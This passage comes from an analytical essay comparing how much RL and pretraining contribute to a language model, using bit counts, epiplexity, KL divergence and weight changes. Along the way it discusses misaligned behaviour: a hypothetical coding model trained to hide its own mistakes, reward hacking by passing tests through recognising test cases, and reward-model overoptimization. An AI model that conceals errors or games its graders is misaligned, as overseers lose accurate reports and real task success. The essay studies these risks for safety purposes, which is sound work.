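They trained on GSM8K, a set of 7,500 mathematics word problems, and rewarded correct final answers. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, and reached 95% with 120 trained parameters. Supervised training on example solutions reached only 83% and 84% with updates of the same sizes. They suggest that rewards help the model separate relevant features from irrelevant ones, because only the relevant features of an attempt correlate with success. Example solutions don't mark which details are relevant, so supervised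 training must also store the incidental ones.

The experiment also separates bits supplied from bits stored. RL made four attempts at each problem in each of three passes. These 90,000 attempts supplied at most 90,000 bits of reward, and the update stores 208 bits.

The set-up may explain part of the jump from 76%. In a second experiment, with harder training problems and a different answer format, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before RL and 91.8% after RL on 13 parameters. The improvement was larger on harder tests. The average over six tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%, compared with 55.2% after RL on all 7.6 billion parameters. The starting scores and the full-training scores come from an earlier study, so this comparison is rough, but a tiny update clearly achieved a good part of the improvement from full training.

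A 26-byte file can't contain the ability to read a word problem, plan a calculation and carry it out. Its 13 numbers do nothing without the pretrained weights, which also determine the directions the numbers adjust. The file can be this short because it only selects one of the many possible adjustments to a model that pretraining has already built. Morris and colleagues think the knowledge for solving these problems may already be in the model, so that RL mainly has to change its style, for example by making it write longer answers.

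Their comparison of models supports this reading. Larger Qwen models needed fewer trained parameters to reach 95% of the performance that full training gave, probably because they needed shorter instructions. They still got nearly all of RL's benefit, so storing fewer bits doesn't seem to mean that they learned less from it. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. So the number of bits that RL has to store depends heavily on the model it starts from.

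These experiments covered only mathematics, but Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found comparably small updates in programming, general knowledge and database queries. They wanted to prove that an RL-trained model would do well on unseen problems. A small update makes this proof possible because it has little room for memorised answers. For each subject, they first trained a teacher by RL, starting from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B. A student built on the same model then learned from the teacher, but could change only 3,984 numbers. They rounded each of these numbers to one of five values and compressed the result.

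The finished updates took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits, less than a kilobyte each, and the students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. At 2 bits per parameter, Qwen3.5-4B could hold about 8 billion bits, a million times as many as the largest update. Zhu and colleagues could still guarantee accuracy 9 to 51 percentage points above the starting model's, depending on the subject. These sizes are upper limits for the compressed students, and the search that found the updates was much bigger, since each teacher learned from about 100,000 attempts and had far more trainable parameters than the students. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the teacher and applied RL directly to the small update, the guarantees were 15% lower on average.

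### Information for a learner with limited computation

Kolmogorov complexity puts no limit on how long a program may run. A description of the final model can therefore consist of the training code, the tasks, the grader and the random seed, which are enough to repeat the whole of RL from the base model. One of Byrnes's readers remarked that a working RL script fits into 500 lines of Python. By this measure, a run a thousand times longer on the same tasks would store almost no extra information, because only the number of steps in the description would change.

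Finzi and colleagues raise the same difficulty about AlphaZero, DeepMind's system for board games. The rules of chess and the AlphaZero training algorithm are both short, so the trained network has a short description, even though it plays at a superhuman level and its weights take up megabytes. They conclude that the classical measures go wrong because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power.

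Their alternative considers only programs that finish within a time limit T. For a body of data X, they look for the program P that makes this total as small as possible:

(length of P) + (average number of bits needed to specify X using P's predictions)

The length of the best program is the "epiplexity" of the data, the amount of structure that a learner with that much computation can extract. The other term measures how much still looks random to that learner. Although a short program produces the output of a good pseudorandom number generator, the output has almost no epiplexity because a learner with limited time can't find the pattern.

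Epiplexity can be estimated from an ordinary training run by taking the model's loss on each token when that token first appears in training, subtracting the finished model's loss on the same token, and adding up the differences. A token whose loss does not change adds nothing, so the estimate leaves out much of what inflates the count of bits supplied. In web text, chess games and small images, the estimated epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total information. These estimates are rough, and a more rigorous method, in which a student model learns from text that a teacher model generates, typically gives values several times smaller.

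When a learner's computing time is limited, the total information in a dataset can also depend on the order of its parts. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is thought to be very hard. A learner without enough time to factor can therefore predict a list better if it gives the primes before their product than if it gives the product first, although both lists contain the same numbers. Finzi and colleagues prove a general version of this, assuming that certain functions exist that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. With unlimited computation, the order would affect only how the total divides between the parts.

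In a chess experiment, one set of models learned from games written as a list of moves followed by the final position. Another set learned from the same games with the final position first, which is harder because the model must work out how the game got there. With enough compute, the harder order led to higher epiplexity. After fine-tuning, the models trained on it were as good at chess puzzles as the others and better at judging which side was ahead.

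Epiplexity is probably closer than Kolmogorov complexity to what people mean when they ask how much a model learned, but it doesn't yet provide a ratio between pretraining and RL. Finzi and colleagues define a version that takes an existing model as given, but they leave applying it to pretrained language models for later work. RL would pose a further problem because the model keeps generating new training data, so there is no fixed text on which to compare its early and late predictions. The measure also counts structure "irrespective of its content", so a large amount of that structure could have no bearing on the model's values.

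### Bits of selection

Byrnes suggests another way of counting, which starts from what the model can do. He extends his example of RL raising success on a task from 0.1% to 90% back to an untrained network, whose chance he puts at 10⁻¹⁰⁰:

Pretraining: log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) = 322 bits

RL: log₂(0.9 / 10⁻³) = 10 bits

The contributions always add up to the total, because the probability in the middle cancels:

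log₂(p_base / p_start) + log₂(p_final / p_base) = log₂(p_final / p_start)

Bits of selection therefore do well on the tests of measurement. The numbers for pretraining and RL are both logarithms of a change in the same probability, and zero means no change. They also have an advantage over FLOPs, since a stage that has no effect on the task gets no bits. The ratio of about 33 to 1 is well defined, at least on the logarithmic scale, but in percentage points nearly all of the improvement comes from RL.

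The ratio depends on the task and the starting point, though, and we choose both. Take a task that requires one particular ten-token answer. An untrained network with 32,768 possible tokens has a 2⁻¹⁵⁰ chance of producing it. If pretraining raises this to 0.1% and RL raises it to 90%, pretraining gains about 140 bits and RL about 9.8, a ratio of about 14 to 1. Now suppose the answer must begin with 90 tokens of standard wording, which the base model already writes every time. Pretraining gains another 1,350 bits and RL gains none, so the ratio rises to about 152 to 1 even though RL has the same effect as before.

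Byrnes addresses a more serious worry about the choice of task. If prolonged RL can solve problems on which the base model fails every time, RL might contribute much more than 10 bits. He replies that these problems seem to need long answers with many steps, which an untrained network would also be far less likely to produce. His reply holds in simple cases. Suppose a solution takes 20 correct steps in a row, and RL raises the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 95%. The chance of solving the whole problem then rises from 10⁻²⁰ to 36%, so RL contributes 65 bits, compared with 3.2 for a single step. But pretraining's contribution also grows twentyfold, so the ratio is the same as for one step.

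RL makes some outcomes less likely, and the number of bits it contributes to them is negative. Suppose pretraining raises the probability of a certain insult from 2⁻¹⁵⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, and RL then lowers it to 2⁻²⁰. Pretraining has contributed 140 bits and RL −10, so their shares of the 130-bit total are 108% and −8%. The bits add up correctly, but the shares can't be read as the fraction of the outcome that each stage produced. Questions about values often concern such outcomes, because developers use RL partly to suppress things that a base model would say.

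Bits of selection also give little weight to changes that matter a great deal for values. A coding model that finds a mistake in its own finished work can either report it or hide it. If RL raises the chance that it hides the mistake from 50% to 99%, that is less than 1 bit of selection. Pretraining might have contributed hundreds of bits to the same outcome, mostly by making the model write coherent sentences about code.

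An honest report needs those hundreds of bits too, so they cancel when we compare it with a deceptive one. An untrained network is about equally unlikely to produce an honest message and a deceptive one of the same length. Suppose that pretraining makes the honest message four times as likely as the deceptive one, and RL then makes the deceptive one sixteen times as likely as the honest one. In log odds, pretraining moved the model 2 bits towards honesty, and RL moved it 6 bits the other way. These figures are much closer to what someone worried about the model's values would want to know. They can be measured from the model's behaviour before and after RL, without knowing how much training there was.

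### Whether all bits matter equally

The reader who brought up the bakery and its pastry was making a general objection to counting bits. If a model's goals take few bits to specify, the size of the RL update is very weak evidence of how dangerous the model is.

Byrnes replied that pretraining also supplies goal-like patterns. He argued that once the model can use tools, its predictions of what a person would do next can turn into real actions in pursuit of a goal, and that those actions still reflect what people do. Pretraining therefore supplies some of the important bits too, and nobody has a good way of separating them from the trivia.

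The two positions are more compatible than they appear. "Make the tests pass by any means" is a short description of a goal only for a model that has already learned what tests are and how people get around them. A few bits from RL could select such a goal because pretraining had supplied everything it refers to, just as 26 bytes could improve a model's mathematics. This supports both the reader's view that a small update can have large consequences and Byrnes's view that the update works with human material. It doesn't settle which human material RL will select.

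Another reader asked why companies would devote a fifth or more of their training compute to RL if it were as inefficient as the bit counts imply. In response, Byrnes revised one of his headings. He had written that an hour of RL compute should contribute orders of magnitude less to a model's capabilities, and he now writes that it conveys orders of magnitude less information. The reader guessed that most of the bits in pretraining concern things that developers don't care about. If only one in a thousand were useful to them, the example run's ratio of 150,000 to 1 would fall to 150 to 1. That fraction is only an illustration, but it shows how much the ratio can depend on weighting bits by their usefulness, which people usually don't do.

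RL supplies little information, but it partly makes up for this because all of that information concerns success on the task. In pretraining, the information also covers spelling, phrasing and every subject in the corpus. This difference helps to explain how RL can improve a skill quickly, but information that improves the score doesn't necessarily improve the model's values. A program that checks code against tests gives the same passing grade to a proper solution and to one that merely recognises the test cases, so whether the grade makes the model more or less honest depends on which kind of attempt earned it.

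Ord suspects that the shortage of information in RL limits how broadly a model learns more than how deeply. Larger pretraining runs improved models in many areas that nobody had targeted, and he expects RL to improve them in fewer such areas. If the same were true of values, much of the human prior might remain outside the tasks used in RL.

The compressed updates of Zhu and colleagues offer a limited check on this idea, for abilities only. They tested each student on the three subjects it had not trained on. The 7,726-bit mathematics update raised guaranteed accuracy in all three, by as much as 25.9 points in general knowledge. The 7,987-bit database update, however, lowered guaranteed accuracy in mathematics by 4 points. A few thousand bits can thus affect a model well beyond the tasks that produced them, and two updates of nearly equal size can have quite different effects.

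## Divergence between output distributions

Bits of selection describe one outcome at a time, and somebody has to choose the outcome. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, avoids that choice by averaging over everything a model might write. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, it is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

Each logarithm is the number of bits of selection needed to move outcome x from its probability under Q to its probability under P. The average weights each outcome by its probability under P. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

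In July 2026 Byrnes suggested comparing the random start with the base model in this way, and then the base model with the RL model. As a ratio, the proposal is

D(RL model‖base model) / D(base model‖random start)

Byrnes could not immediately find any literature that made the comparison. The ratio is promising in some respects, because both numbers are in bits, a divergence of zero means that training did not change what the model writes, and a model's output is more closely related to its values than a FLOP count is. But the ratio's size depends on several conventions, and the divergences for the two stages don't generally add up to the divergence for the whole run.

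### What researchers have measured

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published both halves of the ratio for one model, though several groups have measured the RL half. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, studied two open models, Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B, whose RL versions were trained from the base model without supervised fine-tuning. They compared the base and RL models' predictions for each token of the RL models' answers to mathematics problems, given the same preceding text. The divergence in both directions peaked within the first two tokens and then stayed small.

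RL made certain openings much more likely at those first tokens. The probability that Olmo opened with a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay" rose from 14% to 65%, and the probability that Qwen opened with "Alright," rose from 4% to 58%. If we count only whether an answer opens this way, RL moved Olmo about 1.0 bits from its base model and Qwen about 1.7 bits.

These small shifts had large effects. When Wang and colleagues supplied the opening and let the unmodified base model continue, Olmo's accuracy on a standard set of problems rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL model. Starting the base model's response with an apology made it more likely to refuse both harmful and harmless requests, while starting with "Okay," made it more likely to comply with harmful ones. A low divergence is therefore poor evidence that RL left a model's behavior unchanged.

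*Rebellious Student* (2026) reports a similar pattern using Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. Models trained with GRPO, a common RL algorithm, stayed close to the base model at most positions. Models trained with the paper's own method, which is meant to increase exploration, departed from the base model far more often. Tokens that the base model had given less than a 1 in 1,000 chance became the first choice over ten times as often as they did under GRPO. The amount of divergence therefore depends a good deal on the kind of RL.

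For pretraining, developers usually measure loss. The two are related, because the fall in loss on human text is a difference between two divergences:

loss(start) − loss(base) = D(human text‖start) − D(human text‖base)

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Coverage Principle* that nobody can calculate either divergence on the right in general, because the true probabilities of human text are unknown. The difference between the two can be calculated because the unknown part cancels. If the example run has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens and its loss falls from 15 bits per token to 3, pretraining has brought the model 12 bits per token closer to human text.

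Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that laboratories pace their progress with limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own loss curve and a list of drawbacks. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss "does not depend on" the RL stage, because it describes the model before RL begins. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's figures. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, as one would expect if o3 was built on GPT-4o, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

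Running the finished RL model on the same human text would show how its loss has changed. But the loss may well have risen, since RL doesn't train the model to predict web pages. If it rose from 3 bits per token to 3.2, RL's contribution would be −0.2 bits, even if the model had become far more capable.

### Choices that change the ratio

The measured divergence between two language models depends on the text used to compare them, because each prediction depends on the tokens before it. One of Byrnes's readers relayed a colleague's summary that post-trained models have low divergence from the base model on pretraining data. On answers to the kind of problem used in RL, the divergence can be much higher. The choice of text also affects measurements of pretraining loss. OpenAI measures its loss on text from its own codebase, as Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) explain in *Interpreting a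 recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. That is a sensible test of a coding model, but it could give quite different results from a test on letters or novels.

Averaging over ordinary text can also hide the cases that matter most for values. RL made the coding model 99% likely to hide its own mistake, up from 50%, which is a divergence of 0.92 bits in that situation. If the situation comes up once in 10,000 responses and RL changes nothing else, the average divergence is 0.00009 bits per response.

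The direction of the comparison also determines whether losing an old habit or gaining a new one counts for more. Suppose a base model insults the user in half of its replies to rude messages, and RL reduces this to one reply in 1,000. D(RL‖base) is then 1.0 bits, while D(base‖RL) is 4.0 bits. If RL removed the insults completely, D(RL‖base) would still be 1 bit, but D(base‖RL) would be infinite. If RL instead raised the rate of insults from one reply in 1,000 to half, D(RL‖base) would be 4.0 bits and D(base‖RL) would be 1.0 bits.

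The ratio can also depend on response length. The divergence for a whole response is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so it tends to grow with length. In a graph-reasoning task, *The Coverage Principle* found that the divergence between trained models and their data grew in proportion to sequence length. If both divergences in the ratio grew this way, it would not matter whether they were measured per token or per response. But RL's divergence may be concentrated in the first few tokens. Suppose RL moves a model 4 bits in the first two tokens only, while the base model is 12 bits from its random initialization at every token. The ratio of pretraining to RL is then 300 to 1 for 100-token answers and 30,000 to 1 for 10,000-token answers, although RL has made the same change in both cases.

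Then there is the random start itself, whose loss is about log₂ V bits per token for a vocabulary of V tokens. The base model's divergence from it is

D(base‖start) = log₂ V − H(base)

where H is the average entropy of the base model's predictions. With 32,768 tokens and an entropy of 3 bits, this gives 12 bits per token. Now suppose the developer adds another 32,768 entries to the vocabulary that never occur in any text. The start moves to 16 bits, and pretraining's contribution rises from 12 bits to 13. Nobody would notice a difference in the finished model.

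The formula depends only on how predictable the base model's text is. A model trained on an invented language with the same average entropy would also be 12 bits from its starting point, though it would have learned nothing about people. The ratio's denominator therefore can't measure the human prior.

Reversing the direction doesn't help, because D(start‖base) weights every token in the vocabulary equally, including the thousands that make no sense in a given sentence. If the base model gives a typical token a probability of 2⁻⁴⁰, the divergence is about 25 bits, and it mostly reflects how small the model makes the probabilities of absurd continuations. Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed 1 bit, so it avoids such extremes, but it would also reduce pretraining's 12 bits per token to less than 1.

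### Why the two divergences do not add

Even if everyone agreed on these conventions, the two quantities in the ratio would not be parts of a whole. The table illustrates this with three imaginary training histories for a model with only four possible outputs. Each history starts with a probability of 0.25 for every output.

| Base model | RL model | D(base‖start) | D(RL‖base) | D(RL‖start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
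| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.64 | 1.68 | 0.64 |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.81, 0.09, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1.06 |

In the first history, pretraining gives the model a strong preference for the first output, and RL switches that preference to the second. Pretraining moves the model 0.64 bits and RL moves it 1.68 bits, for a total of 2.33 bits when summed before rounding. Yet the RL model ends up 0.64 bits from where pretraining began, the same distance as the base model. If a second round of RL undid the first, the sum would rise to 4.01 bits, but the result would be the base model again.

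In the second history, the sum is too small. RL strengthens a preference that pretraining had begun to form, and the finished model is 0.64 bits from the start, although the two stages sum to only 0.34. Since the sum can be too large or too small, no fixed correction would repair it. In the first history, RL's 1.68 bits are 72% of the 2.33-bit sum, but that isn't RL's share of the movement, because the sum doesn't measure total movement.

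The exact relation between the three divergences is

D(RL‖start) = D(RL‖base) + Σ RL(x) log₂ (base(x) / start(x))

The last term is weighted by the RL model's probabilities. It would equal D(base‖start) if it were weighted by the base model's probabilities, so the divergences add only if both weightings give the same average. When the start is uniform, this means that the RL model's outputs must have the same average surprisal under the base model as the base model's own outputs. In the first history, these averages are 3.04 bits and 1.36 bits, so the sum is too large by 1.68 bits.

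### A special case in which they do add

The third history in the table passes this test. Suppose the four outputs are a formal English reply, a casual English reply, a formal French reply and a casual French reply. Pretraining makes 90% of replies English and leaves the tone evenly split. RL then makes 90% of replies formal, in both languages, without changing the share of English. Each stage contributes 0.53 bits, and the finished model is 1.06 bits from the starting point.

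This is an instance of a general result by the mathematician Imre Csiszár, often called the Pythagorean identity because it resembles the theorem about right-angled triangles. Take all the distributions that share certain averages, such as 90% English, and find the one with the smallest divergence from the start. This distribution is the information projection of the start onto the set. If the base model is that projection, and the RL model is any other member of the set, then

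D(RL‖start) = D(RL‖base) + D(base‖start)

Pretraining must therefore leave the model as close to the random start as its learned averages permit, and RL must preserve all of those averages.

Real training need not do either. Pretraining lowers the loss on human text and doesn't look for the distribution closest to the start. These two aims coincide for exponential families, a class of models in which log-probabilities are weighted sums of fixed features, but a neural network changes its features as it learns. RL's objective doesn't refer to the corpus, and developers often use RL to change averages that pretraining set, such as how often the model is rude. Assuming that RL preserves these averages is close to assuming that it leaves the human prior intact, which is what the ratio argument is meant to establish.

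An idealised form of RL does produce an information projection, but of the base model. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, consider a task with a pass-or-fail grade. If one takes the base model's own attempts, discards the failures and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest, the result is the always-passing distribution nearest to the base model. Call it N. Every other distribution q that always passes then satisfies

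D(q‖base) = D(q‖N) + log₂ (1/p)

where p is the base model's success rate. If the base model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, perfect success requires at least 10 bits of divergence, the same as the bits of selection. Anything beyond that is a preference among passing answers that the grade did not call for. This is an informative way to divide the effect of RL, and the random start plays no part in it. Even here, Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the distributions a neural network can represent don't generally have the geometry needed to guarantee that training reaches the nearest solution.

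### What divergence from the starting model is good for

Divergence is much more useful for comparing RL runs that began from the same model. Researchers can then measure divergence on the same text and in the same direction for every run, and they don't need the randomly initialized model or any ratio to pretraining.

Its most common use is as a penalty during RL. Instead of maximising the score alone, training maximises

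E[R] − β D(model‖reference)

The reference is the model at the start of RL, which is often a fine-tuned model rather than the base model. β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from it. The ideal solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(R/β), where R is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a pass scores 1, a failure scores 0, and β is 0.1, each passing answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely relative to the failures. A success rate of 0.1% then rises to 96%, and the model diverges from the reference by about 9.3 bits.

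In that solution, the passing answers keep their relative probabilities. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that real training departs from this ideal, since models tend to give less varied answers after RL. Developers of reasoning models often drop the penalty, but this doesn't necessarily let a model drift freely. In *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 1–3 billion parameters with no penalty, using adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Accuracy held up in these short runs, and larger adapters led to more divergence.

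Researchers have also used divergence to track when a model begins to exploit its score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let one reward model, the "gold" model, stand in for human judgement, and trained "proxy" models to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and plotted the gold score against the divergence from the initial model. The gold score first rose and then fell. For RL, the curve that fitted was

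gold score = d (a − b ln d), where d = √D(model‖initial model)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, chosen for illustration, the gold score peaks at a divergence of 20 nats and falls back to zero at 148.

Two methods can start from the same model, diverge from it equally, and still have different effects. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. At a given divergence, RL had progressed less than best-of-n, both in raising the gold score and in later lowering it. If two ways of optimizing the same score differ this much per bit, there is little reason to expect a bit of pretraining to have the same effect as a bit of RL. In the same experiments, a KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score.

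*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later fitted the curve to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the turning point depends on the number of human comparisons behind the proxy. The same divergence could be harmless or harmful depending on the quality of the proxy, so divergence alone doesn't show whether a model has improved.

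*RL's Razor* concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities while a model learns a new task. This is closer to the question of how much of the human prior survives. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, some by RL and some by supervised fine-tuning. The RL runs used a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. The researchers then measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, which covered areas such as common sense and programming. At equal performance on the new task, the RL models had forgotten much less than the supervised ones.

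The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence D(starting model‖trained model), measured on the new task alone. A curve based on it accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. The relationship was stronger in a toy experiment with a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Further training rewarded the network for naming any even digit when shown an even one, and any odd digit when shown an odd one, so many patterns of answers were equally correct. Divergence on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing. KL divergence in the opposite direction accounted for 93%, and no measure of change in the weights accounted for more than 58%.

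Two further tests with the toy network suggest that the output distribution a network ends up with matters more than the training method. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned the network on correct labels chosen to minimise divergence, it forgot even less than with RL. When they fine-tuned a network on an RL-trained network's answers, it matched the RL network on both tasks. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. The two that used the model's own attempts shifted the model less than the two that used outside examples, whether or not the method also penalised wrong answers. This fits the idealised picture, in which RL reweights answers that the model already gives.

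In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting. They tested Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. In one case, training Llama 3.1 8B on an arithmetic game by RL raised its accuracy on the game by 60 points and left its average on other tasks about the same. Supervised fine-tuning raised its accuracy by 26 points and lowered that average by 36. Removing the KL penalty made little difference in most runs, and they attributed RL's advantage to training on the model's own recent outputs.

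They also built a simple simulation in which a probability curve had to keep an old peak while learning a new one. The RL-like method forgot slightly more than the imitation-like one when the curve could have only one peak, but kept the old peak largely intact when it could have two. How much a model forgets may therefore depend on its structure before training, as well as on how far training moves it.

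Both studies mainly measured abilities, and both used models far smaller than frontier models. The other tasks in *Retaining by Doing* included two sets of safety tests, which come closer to measuring values. But the 36-point loss is an average over all the tasks, so it doesn't show how the model's handling of harmful requests changed.

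## Change in the weights

Besides comparing what the models write, Byrnes suggested comparing their weights, by measuring how far pretraining moves them from their random starting values and how far RL then moves them. The obvious measure is Euclidean distance, which treats a model's n weights as the coordinates of a point:

distance(θ, θ′) = √((θ₁ − θ′₁)² + … + (θₙ − θ′ₙ)²)

Researchers also report the fraction of weights that changed, the angle between the old and new weights (each treated as one long vector), and the rank of the update. Rank is calculated separately for each weight matrix and is the number of independent directions in which training changed it.

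Distance has the same unit for both stages, and zero means no change, but distances add only when both moves are in the same direction. If pretraining moves the weights 100 units and RL moves them 1 more at right angles, the finished model is 100.005 units from the start. If RL moves them straight back, it is 99 units away. Squared distances do add when the moves are at right angles, but their ratio is 10,000 to 1 instead of 100 to 1, and there is no reason in the model to prefer either ratio.

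### How many weights RL changes

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after RL, counting preference methods such as DPO as RL. RL left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged to within 0.00001. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% unchanged. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model for over 8,000 steps, and 86% of its weights stayed the same.

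The unchanged weights seem to have played little part in the training. For two RL methods, Mukherjee and colleagues froze every weight that had not changed during a first run and trained again from the same starting point. Over 90% of the weights ended up within 0.00001 of their values in the first run, and all of them within 0.0001. Average test scores were slightly higher than after the first run.

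This sparsity depends more on the training text than on the method, because training has less to change when the text is close to what the model already writes. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on answers unlike the model's own left less than 8% unchanged.

The percentages also depend on rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, and a change of less than half a step is lost to rounding. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a test that accounts for this and found that RL left 36–92% of weights unchanged, a wider range than in the earlier study. When they raised the learning rate, most of this sparsity disappeared. Shenfeld and colleagues trained in a 32-bit format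 and got the same performance with no sparsity. The fraction of weights changed can therefore range from a small minority to nearly all with no difference in the model's performance.

### Where the changes fall

Sparse updates can have high rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the updates in the four models they checked had over 99% of the maximum possible rank. In a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix, changing only the 4,000 weights on the diagonal, or 0.025% of the total, is enough to give the update full rank. High rank also doesn't mean that RL needed that many directions, since the 13-parameter experiment achieved much of the benefit with far fewer.

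Different RL runs tend to change the same weights, which rounding can't explain. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. In a middle layer, 55–60% of the weights that changed in at least one of two runs changed in both, compared with 37–47% expected by chance. The changes were mostly outside the weights that carry each matrix's dominant directions. RL barely rotated those directions, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them much more.

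To find the cause, they scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base in ways that left its outputs the same, then ran RL again. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in those two layers but stayed high in the others. So the arrangement of weights that pretraining happened to produce influences where RL makes its changes. But RL doesn't have to avoid the dominant directions. The 13-parameter updates worked by recombining them.

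He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, found that post-training changes the strengths of each matrix's main directions all by nearly the same factor and rotates its input and output directions together. Their main experiments used instruction tuning and imitation of reasoning transcripts, but they report the same pattern for two RL algorithms.

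They tested how much the finished model depends on this inherited structure. When they replaced the strengths in an instruction-tuned 1.5-billion-parameter model with those of its own base model, multiplied by a constant, it scored 85.6% on the GSM8K word problems, compared with 85.1% before. It scored zero with strengths from a different base model of the same design, and also when they undid the rotation on only one side of the attention matrices. He and Cao see much the same pattern in supervised training and RL, whereas *The Path Not Taken* stresses the contrast. The two accounts are partly compatible, since a large rotation can still be coordinated.

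The angle between a model's weights before and after further training is small enough to identify the model's origins. *HuRef* (Zeng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared LLaMA-7B with ten models that other developers had built from it by fine-tuning or further pretraining, and found angles between 1 and 5 degrees. For four models of the same size trained from scratch, the angle was about 89 degrees, nearly a right angle. None of the ten derived models was trained with RL, although the paper extends its claim to RL from human feedback. *AWM*, a later paper on identifying base models, lists heavy post-training, including RL, among the serious obstacles, so the angles may be larger after long RL runs.

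A small angle can also come with an obvious change in behaviour. Alpaca, one of the ten, is only about 1 degree from LLaMA-7B, but its fine-tuning turned a text predictor into a model that follows instructions.

All these studies compare a model with its descendants, so they supply only the RL or fine-tuning half of the proposed ratio.

### Whether RL adds new features

A count of changed weights doesn't show whether a model has acquired new concepts or uses old ones differently. In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) examined this more directly. They trained two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same mathematics data, once by RL and once by supervised fine-tuning. They then used a sparse crosscoder, which describes the internal activity of several models with one shared list of features. Each feature gets a score from 0 (only in the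 base model) to 1 (only in the trained model).

Most features scored about 0.5, meaning that both models had them. After supervised fine-tuning, the model had gained many features (scores above 0.8) and lost some (scores close to 0). After RL, few features scored at either extreme. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same contrast.

Yet RL greatly improved performance. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on harder mathematics problems rose from 26% to 77%, and its score on common-sense questions, which were not part of the training, rose from 20% to 50%. Shi and colleagues traced some of the improvement outside mathematics to 50 features in this model and 16 in the larger one. Turning these features off made the RL models fail on 14–46% of the questions that they, but not the base models, had answered correctly. Turning them up in the base models let those models correctly answer 12–56% of the questions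 they had got wrong.

The last two results probably overstate the features' importance. Any disturbance can only lower the score on questions a model answered correctly and raise it on questions it got wrong. Some questions are multiple-choice, so a model can also switch to the right answer by luck. But the features had similar effects on two tests that were not used to select them, so luck is less likely to explain the whole effect.

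Together with the weight measurements, this is decent evidence that RL mostly reuses structure from pretraining. If so, the concepts a model uses after RL are largely the ones it learned from human text, which is relevant to the human prior. The evidence doesn't show that the model uses those concepts for humanlike ends.

### Information and movement

Byrnes estimated that RL might supply 0.01% of the information in training, and inferred that it would also account for 0.01% of the change in the weights unless the learning rates were drastically different. He overlooked how training converts gradients into changes in the weights.

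Developers usually train language models with Adam, an algorithm that rescales gradients, or with one of its relatives. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and another, v, of their squares. Leaving out minor corrections, it then changes the weight by

−η m / √v

where η is the learning rate. If every gradient becomes a thousand times smaller, m and √v both shrink a thousandfold and the weight moves just as far. Each step therefore moves a weight by roughly η at most, however much or little the data has to teach.

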